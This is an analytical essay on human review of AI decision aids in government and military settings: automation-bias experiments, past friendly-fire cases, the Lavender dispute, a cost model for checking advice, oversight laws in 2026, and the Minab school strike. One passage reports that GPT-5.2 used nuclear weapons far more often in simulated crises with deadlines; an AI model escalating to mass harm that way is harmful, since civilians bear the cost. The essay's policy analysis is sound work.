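In experiments by Shaw and Nave, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the quality of advice mattered more than time pressure. The 1,372 participants worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made accurate or faulty. In the first experiment, access to the accurate chatbot raised scores by 25 percentage points, and access to the faulty one lowered them by 15. Time pressure also lowered scores. Accurate advice made up for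 some of this loss, while faulty advice lowered scores whether or not participants were under time pressure.

Time pressure can make people rely on advice less as well as more. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people formed their own view before considering an AI's advice. Those with less time to consider the advice usually relied on it less, perhaps because they kept their first answer. An agency that shortens a review could therefore increase either automation bias or algorithm aversion, depending on whether the official reaches a view before seeing the advice.

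### When AI speeds up the reading

An AI tool can also help by finding evidence faster and leaving the conclusion to the analyst. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave German soldiers 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About a third of the articles were useful, and another third had nothing to do with the attack. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised each article and highlighted names and places. Fifteen had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search.

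The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and those without it scored 11.5, measured against answers from seven experienced analysts. Their probability estimates were also closer to the analysts' estimates. The gain came mainly from factual questions, such as how many people the attack had injured. The researchers found no significant benefit on questions that required an argument from ambiguous or contradictory reports.

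The analysts who set the standard had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average. Every group of soldiers had a time limit, so the experiment shows that the tool helped people in a hurry, but not whether it would have helped people with more time just as much. The groups were small, most of the soldiers were master's students, and one author works for the AI company Aleph Alpha. Still, a tool that takes an analyst straight to the relevant paragraph can leave enough time to check it before a deadline, while a recommendation on its own gives the analyst one more thing to check.

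### Three cases from older automation

In three well-known military cases, officials relied on automation too much in one, too little in another, and judged it correctly in the third. All three involved older systems that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the cases are better evidence about people under pressure than about today's AI.

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and had picked up its civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation found that the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of a possible threat, while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator had also picked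 up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. But the altitude data were clear, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of them. Comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire, the system would probably have corrected the classification as the aircraft's path changed. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18,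 killing the pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low error rate put many of those aircraft at risk.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later said he doubted the warning because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. Most of this account comes from interviews he gave years later, and one correct decision can't show how often such judgements are right.

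A standing order to trust the system would have helped aboard the Vincennes, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, and it would have led Petrov to report an attack. In each case, it was useful to ask what the official could still find out in the time left. The Vincennes crew could have read the altitude again, the Patriot crew could have waited a few seconds, and Soviet radar would have detected real missiles within minutes.

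### The dispute over Lavender

An anonymous source told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation from Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, but the review time remains in dispute. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) quotes the source as saying that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and used the time to make sure that the person was male. Another officer told the same outlets that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

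The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently, but it did not say how long an examination takes. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, also doubt the first reports. Both accounts could be partly true, because a unit under pressure can rush through a procedure that looks thorough on paper, and the 20 seconds may describe just one stage of approval. Records of how long each file stayed open and what the officer looked at could settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

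How many errors officers catch depends on what they check as well as how long they take. The same reporting put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. An officer who confirms only that the person is male can catch the cases in which the system picked a woman, but will miss every case in which it picked the wrong man. Spending five minutes on that question instead of 20 seconds would find no more errors.

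### When a check is worth the delay

Four quantities determine whether an official should check advice before acting on it: the chance e that the advice is wrong, the chance d that a check finds the error, the loss L avoided by finding it, and the harm c caused by the delay. Acting without checking leads to an average loss of e × L per case. Checking prevents a share d of that loss but causes harm c whether or not the advice was wrong. A check is therefore worth making when e × d × L is greater than c.

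L and c must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of delay. Suppose an agency decides that acting on a wrong recommendation is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. If 3 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a check finds half of the errors (d = 0.5), the check is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 15 minutes. If haste reduces d to 0.1, the check is worth only 3 minutes. An official who then skips a five-minute check is acting sensibly, but the agency has already lost most of the protection the check gave. Rather than insist on a check that finds so few errors, the agency would do better to restore d, for example by giving reviewers one question that is likely to expose a mistake.

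The right value for e is the error rate for cases like the one at hand. A detector that is usually right in the desert may usually be wrong in snow. Disagreement between the official and the tool is also evidence that the tool is wrong. In the earlier example, the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the official is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool is then wrong in about 10 per cent of the cases where they agree (60 of 620) and 37 per cent of those where they disagree (140 of 380). With d at 0.5 and L at 1,000, a check is worth about 48 minutes when they agree and 184 when they disagree. This difference is a good reason to have officials record a quick answer before they see the advice, provided they have time to form one.

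Checks can also lead officials to reject good advice. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct recommendations, and each mistake is as bad as a delay of 200 minutes. This subtracts 0.97 × 0.02 × 200, or about 4 minutes, from the value of the check. The careful check is still worth about 11 minutes of delay, but the hurried one now does slightly more harm than good, even if it takes no time.

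Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked the AI's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing the task than about understanding how the AI had produced the result. Some noticed only later that their attention had slipped. If an agency leaves officials to decide for themselves how closely to check AI advice, they will set different thresholds. Officials also have a personal stake in deciding quickly, because a superior may complain about a delay while the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone else.

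### What volume does to checking

A tool can create time pressure by producing more recommendations than its reviewers can handle. Twenty reviewers who each work ten hours have 12,000 minutes between them, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations, which is about the number of targets US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran. If the tool produces 5,000 recommendations, they have 2.4 minutes for each.

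The table assumes that 3 per cent of recommendations are wrong, that a 12-minute check finds half of the errors, and that a 2.4-minute check finds a tenth. The last row also assumes that the agency can identify 1,000 risky recommendations that contain 90 of the 150 errors.

| Workload and method | Wrong recommendations | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 12 minutes for each | 30 | 15 | 15 |
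| 5,000, with 2.4 minutes for each | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| 5,000, with 12 minutes for each of the riskiest 1,000 | 150 | 45 | 105 |

When the number of recommendations rises fivefold, the number of missed errors rises ninefold, even though a person reviews every recommendation and the tool is no less accurate than before. A full check of 1,000 randomly chosen cases would find 15 errors, no more than the hurried review of all 5,000. The improvement in the last row comes from knowing where errors are likely, which requires having tested the tool in different conditions.

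The other 4,000 recommendations still contain 60 errors (1.5 per cent). Checking one recommendation is worth 0.015 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 7.5 minutes, less than the 12 it takes, so under the rule the agency should skip it. Skipping checks may be acceptable for reminders about missed paperwork. If a wrong recommendation could kill a family, an agency would have to set L far higher than 1,000 minutes. At 10,000, each check is worth 75 minutes, and the agency should hold unchecked cases until someone can review them. Giving all 5,000 a 12-minute check on the same day would take 100 reviewers.

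Even 12 minutes is optimistic, because reviewers need breaks and may be less alert in the tenth hour than in the first. Fysh and Bindemann found that accuracy also fell as a session went on, apart from any effect of the time targets, and that participants became more inclined to answer that two photographs showed the same person. A tired reviewer of target files might similarly become more inclined to choose "approve".

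### Buying time and keeping a way back

Officials should first ask whether the deadline is real. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation, as when a missile will land in less than 30 minutes, from time pressure that an organisation creates by pushing staff to keep pace with a machine. A commander can remove the second kind by asking for fewer recommendations. Staff may also need to be told that they can slow down, since participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study kept hurrying after the timer was removed, and those in Haduong and Smith's study left a third of their time unused.

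Faster detection does not necessarily leave more time to decide. Some supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope that it will identify a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that verifying the AI's report may use up the time gained. If the system reports a launch three minutes earlier but officers need five extra minutes to confirm the report, leaders have two minutes less. The argument is strongest when AI replaces a method that officers could verify faster. If they would have spent the same five minutes checking the old system's warning, leaders gain the full three minutes.

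An agency can also do some of the checking before the emergency. It can confirm old map entries, arrange a direct line to someone with independent information, and decide which single fact would reverse each kind of recommendation. These steps raise d without adding delay when the recommendation arrives.

If there is still no time for a proper check, the official can look for a step that is easy to undo. A benefits officer who suspects fraud can ask for documents before stopping a payment, and a commander can keep a vehicle under watch instead of striking it. Such a step lowers L in the rule. If the loss from an error is 50 minutes instead of 1,000, a check beforehand is worth less than a minute, and the official can act now and check afterwards. But steps that look reversible can do lasting damage. A family may lose its home while a payment is on hold, and an adversary may mistake a defensive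 alert for preparation to attack.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a value for e, which nobody may know in a crisis. If a check finds half of the errors, L is 1,000 and the check takes 10 minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever e is above 2 per cent. If an official knows only that e is between 1 and 20 per cent, the check could be worth anything from 5 to 100 minutes, so the rule gives no clear answer. There is a good case for using the upper end of the range when a wrong decision is irreversible. The deadline may also change e. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline, so a language model's error rate in tests without time pressure may not apply in an emergency.

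The rule also treats each recommendation separately, although one fault can affect many. A 3 per cent error rate could mean about 30 unrelated mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations. It could also mean that a corrupted file makes every recommendation wrong on 3 days in 100, while the tool is right on the other days. The average is the same, but the second pattern can cause a disaster within hours. It also makes an early check far more valuable, because finding the corrupted file can prevent the rest of that day's errors. Reviewers who rely on the same file as the tool will probably miss the fault however long they look, so at least some checks should use a separate source.

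In a conflict, the adversary can influence every number in the rule. It can raise e by disguising ordinary vehicles as launchers, or lower d by sending out hundreds of cheap decoys so that reviewers have only seconds for each. The harm from delay also depends on what the adversary does next, since a launcher may stay where it is for an hour or fire in the next minute. An adversary that learns officers skip the check whenever time is short also has a reason to keep them under time pressure.

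## Writing the rules before the tool is used

An agency has to settle in advance who may overrule the tool, who else should look at the case and what to write down, because an official with two minutes left to decide has no time to work these out. Most governments rely on one general rule, that a person must make or review the final decision, but there is a serious argument that this rule makes bad tools seem more trustworthy than they are.

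### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not affect bail scores, because a judge already makes the decision, and an agency can satisfy it by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" review usually requires someone who understands the tool and weighs everything relevant, but explanations can increase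 trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green's other objection is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and the score can improve sentencing only by changing some. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy, but its ruling did not change the tool.

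Defenders of human review reply that trained people do catch errors. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good judgement and basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if they can't see how it works. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees no weapon. The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally, but some evidence supports it. Allegheny County's call screeners caught some of the faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial apparently made better decisions with a score than without one.

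Green argues that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than their original job. This seems right when the official has only the information the tool has, but much less convincing when the official also has a phone call or a second photograph, as the screeners and the guard did. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But it does support Green's practical point, because review that works in one office can fail in another, and an agency can't assume its own will work.

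### Demanding evidence first

Green would make the agency justify the tool before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool has proved in tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
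| Tool is trustworthy | The tool decides, wholly or mainly | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |

Wherever people would work with the tool, the agency would have to test the two together. It would start with cheap experiments on lay people to find the obvious problems, then run experiments with the officials. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's approval. Green found no policy that required testing officials and a tool together before deployment.

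The main advantage of this approach is that it finds failures before they hurt anyone. A weakness is that it requires an agency to justify the tool but not the process the tool would replace. Amsterdam did much of what Green asks, then dropped its welfare model and went back to caseworkers whose bias it had not corrected. An agency could avoid this by putting its current process through the same tests. It is also hard to get public approval for a secret military tool. A legislative committee with security clearance could review one, but it would hear from fewer outside critics.

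Some bills in the US Congress would write a standard of evidence into law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgement, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people. That standard is clear, but a tool could meet it on average while failing badly in snow. It also does not measure whether officers do better with the tool than without it. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to Green's proposal, since it would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and the system work together.

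The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office run these tests. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

An agency should also write down which decisions the tool may not inform, because staff tend to start using a helpful tool for new tasks. The Senate draft flatly bans three uses of AI, according to Just Security: any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. A flat ban on a specific decision, such as a nuclear launch, is easy to follow in a crisis, and nobody can argue it away case by case. But it still applies if the tool later becomes better than people at making that decision. It can also miss other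 steps that influence the decision. Liang notes that the draft does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

### Who judges first, and who judges second

Psychologists call a step that makes people think before they accept advice a "cognitive forcing function". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The three designs made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they rated the most helpful designs lowest. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Swaroop and colleagues' timed experiment also found that answering first reduced reliance on poor advice but slowed people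 down.

A first answer also helps the agency because it records what the official thought before the tool could influence them. The main risk is that staff who are busy or dislike the step will enter "approve" every time and wait for the tool's answer. A supervisor can detect this fairly easily, because placeholder answers hardly vary from case to case.

A second reviewer may catch errors in AI advice that the first one misses, but there is little direct evidence on how well second reviewers perform. Suppose each of two reviewers can find half of a tool's errors. If they work separately and their chances of finding any given error are unrelated, they find 75 per cent between them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature, relaxes and finds only a fifth of the remaining errors, they find 60 per cent, and the agency uses twice the staff time to find 10 more errors in every 100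 than one reviewer would.

Sending only some cases to the second reviewer usually saves work. In the earlier example, where the tool is right 80 per cent of the time and the official 70 per cent, they disagree on 380 of 1,000 cases, and those cases contain 140 of the tool's 200 errors. A second reviewer who reads only the disagreements therefore sees 70 per cent of the tool's errors while reading 38 per cent of the cases. Gillibrand's bill would instead send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra review. That could miss the worst errors if the tool's own confidence scores determine which outputs count as uncertain, because a tool can give high confidence scores to outputs that are mostly wrong, as the Air Force's missile detector did.

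Neither reviewer helps much without enough time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An agency that requires review should therefore also set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, and stop the queue when reviewers reach the limit.

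### Overrides that need a form

Some agencies, such as the one in Allegheny County, require officials to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but require neither when officials agree with the tool. Such a rule has a good reason behind it, since most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made things worse when they overruled the algorithm. But it also gives tired officials a reason to agree, because agreeing takes less work.

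Suppose an official doubts 20 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, correctly in 12 cases and wrongly in 8. Overriding all 20 corrects 12 errors and creates 8, a net gain of 4. The agency then introduces a form that requires written reasons for each override, and the official overrides only 10. If writing out the reasons exposes the weak ones, 9 of those 10 overrides might be correct and 1 wrong, a net gain of 8. If the official instead gets tired of the forms and drops half the overrides at random, about 6 of the remaining 10 would be correct and 4 wrong, a net gain of about 2. The form could double the benefit of overrides or halve it, and the agency can't tell which without checking how the overrides turned out.

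Requiring officials to justify some of their agreements with the tool, as well as their disagreements, can at least make the burden more even. A computer could pick those agreements at random after the decision, so that officials can't avoid paperwork just by agreeing.

Agencies should not set a target for how often officials disagree with a tool. Green describes European and British guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the tool too often. But if a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will agree 95 times. One who agrees only 80 times has made at least 15 mistakes. Planting known errors, as in the military exercises suggested earlier, is a much better test of whether reviewers are paying attention.

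### Logs and the off switch

A useful log records the tool's version, its advice, the official's first answer, the final decision, how long the file stayed open and what the official looked at. Investigators can then reconstruct a bad decision, and supervisors can see if reviews have become a formality. But staff who know that every click is recorded may choose whatever looks easiest to defend, and a log containing personal or secret data needs protection.

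Logs probably fail most often because nobody is assigned to read them. In Michigan, appeal judges were recording faults in the unemployment system more than a year before the agency stopped its automatic fraud findings. Logs can also omit important information. Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills would require records of technical failures, but few specifically require records of civilian harm or of officers relying too much on the system.

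A rule that uses the log to decide when to switch the tool off gives someone a reason to read the log. Suppose a tool had an error rate of 3 per cent in tests. Each week, staff who can't see the tool's advice decide a random sample of 200 cases with full information, and the agency suspends the tool if it was wrong in 13 or more. At a 3 per cent error rate, the sample should contain about 6 errors, and chance would produce 13 or more in less than 1 per cent of weeks, or roughly once every two years. The table shows how quickly the rule would detect a decline in accuracy.

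| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 | Chance of suspension in one week | Chance within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 6 | Under 1 per cent | About 3 per cent |
| 6 per cent | 12 | About 42 per cent | About 89 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 20 | About 97 per cent | Almost certain |

A lower threshold would catch a decline sooner but would also suspend a sound tool more often. The agency should choose the threshold before launch, when no one's reputation or budget depends on the tool yet. It should also give the decision to someone whose performance targets don't depend on how many cases the office completes.

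An off switch is only useful if staff can still do the work without the tool, and people lose skills they stop using. The Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills its personnel need. Regular days without the tool would maintain those skills and give the agency fresh data on how well its officials do on their own.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a Detroit facial recognition match led police to arrest the wrong man, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green uses the case to show how a human reviewer can shield the people who bought the tool from blame. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not made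 the decision to use the tool in Detroit.

Several proposals would require naming one responsible person. Schiff's bill would require a designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific individual named for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Naming one person makes it harder for those involved to blame someone else. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the time and authority to refuse. The agency's head should separately sign for the decision to adopt the tool, the test results and the reviewers' workload, since no reviewer controls these.

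Some people think certain decisions need an accountable person, however accurate the tool is. Wood and Rebera argue that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, and that a targeting system may correctly identify a lawful target but miss a moral reason not to attack it. Green cites Binns's related argument that justice for an individual requires human judgement about ethics and context. A more practical reason is that a defendant can challenge a judge's stated reasons on appeal, whereas a score alone includes no reasons to challenge.

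Keeping an accountable person in charge is harder to justify when that person is less accurate than the tool. Suppose a tool alone would wrongly jail 100 of 10,000 defendants, and judges who give reasons would wrongly jail 130. Supporters of the judges must explain why having reasons justifies wrongly jailing 30 more people. They could reply that appeals will free some of the 130, but a court could allow appeals against the tool's decisions too. The argument for a human decision-maker is weakest for tasks like adding up a claimant's wages and strongest for decisions that are mainly about values, such as how much risk to civilians a military strike may carry, which an accuracy score can't settle.

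The recorded reasons also have to be the ones that actually led to the decision. An official who follows a score and then composes a justification is only formally accountable, and a language model can now write that justification in seconds. Writing brief reasons before the tool's advice appears would make it harder to justify a decision this way.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rule. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. High-risk systems include many tools used in policing, asylum, courts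 and public benefits, but the Act exempts military systems. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so Green's objection still applies.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery.

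US civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, it requires testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum requires more evidence than Article 14 does, but AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so agencies can argue that advisory tools are exempt. It also excludes national security systems.

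The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons but not advisory systems like Maven. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

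Congress has considered closing the gap itself. Section 1524 of the House defence bill would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the House proposal a "big change". The more detailed Senate draft covers AI used in targeting, sorts systems into two tiers by risk, and requires records of how a system selected targets and a central file of failures and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The House and Senate provisions will bind the Pentagon only if that text includes them and becomes law.

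Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills specifies how much time a reviewer needs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. With 1,000 targets a day, three stages and 12 minutes per review, this would take 600 hours of work a day, or 60 reviewers on ten-hour shifts. A commander with 20 reviewers could approve about 333 targets a day under such a rule. If the law doesn't limit the number of targets or fund more reviewers, each review will probably get shorter.

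## The Minab school strike, examined step by step

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, combined several of the problems described so far. The target record was years out of date, software was drawing up target lists in minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials whose accounts do not always agree.

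### The strike and its victims

On 28 February 2026, a Saturday and a school day in Iran, the first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school began phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. The provincial governor said the school was struck at about 10:45. But a father who was at the door when the missile hit remembered arriving at about 11:20, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), so the exact time is uncertain.

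The weapon was almost certainly a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, The New York Times, 11 March) described a verified video of one hitting the naval base beside the school. No other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The article's sources said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A UN fact-finding mission later reached the same conclusion and counted two missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump has said he does not think the United States did it.

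The monitoring group Airwars has the best count of the dead. It identified 157 people by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. The UN mission also gives 157 dead and 123 children, so the two counts may share sources. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives it as the number of children, plus 14 adults. Reporters repeating the total may have turned it into a count of children.

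The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers near it, opened three public entrances and marked out a sports field. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Of the two sites, only the base was a lawful target. Just Security points out that misclassifying a building can't make it a lawful target, however confident people are in the classification.

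### Why the building was still on the list

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A source told The Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war, was probably responsible for the Minab entry. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, analysts might not review it again until someone considers striking it.

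The DIA's entry still listed the school as a military target when it reached Central Command, and officers there used the agency's data to create the coordinates. Sources disagree about what kind of military site the entry described. One told The Washington Post that it was a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts describe a naval or IRGC facility.

At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people developing targets never learned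 of it.

The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

A linked database would probably have been the most direct remedy, because it could have shown the analyst's note to everyone who opened the entry. New satellite pictures might have helped less than one would expect. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area were already there, and would have shown them. Analysts would have needed to compare it with even older pictures to see that the building's use had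 changed.

This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched. Iran's navy had likewise been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

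### Checks that could have caught the error

Central Command had several opportunities to catch the error before the strike. The Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources believed this contributed directly to the strike.

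An alert about old data is weaker evidence than the analyst's note. It shows that an entry may be wrong but not what is wrong with it, and if hundreds of entries carry the same alert, officers may start ignoring them. Even so, the alerts gave commanders a list of targets to recheck, and they could have held those targets back until someone had rechecked them.

American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip the step on the first day of a campaign. Vetting would probably have caught the error if the analysts had looked for fresh evidence of how Iran used the building, but it would have been much less useful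 if they had only confirmed that the coordinates matched the database.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes another review that takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can send the target for analysis by software that compares satellite images in fine detail. This software might well have detected the new walls and entrance, but it was commonly used only after a person became suspicious. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested the analysis for Minab.

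A search of public sources would have been quicker. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been easy to find online for years, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it is hard to argue that a web search was not feasible. The organisation says that serious violations are war crimes if individuals commit them deliberately or recklessly, so an investigation needs to establish who knew about the alerts and what they did about them. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

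Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, he cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had directed the Pentagon to set up. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped it from updating the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. The cuts therefore halted work that might have fixed an existing problem.

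A civilian-harm review would probably have had a good chance of catching the error, even if its staff had started from the same faulty database entry. Before a strike on the naval base, they would have had to ask who lived, worked or studied nearby, and they would have found the school that way whether or not the database listed it.

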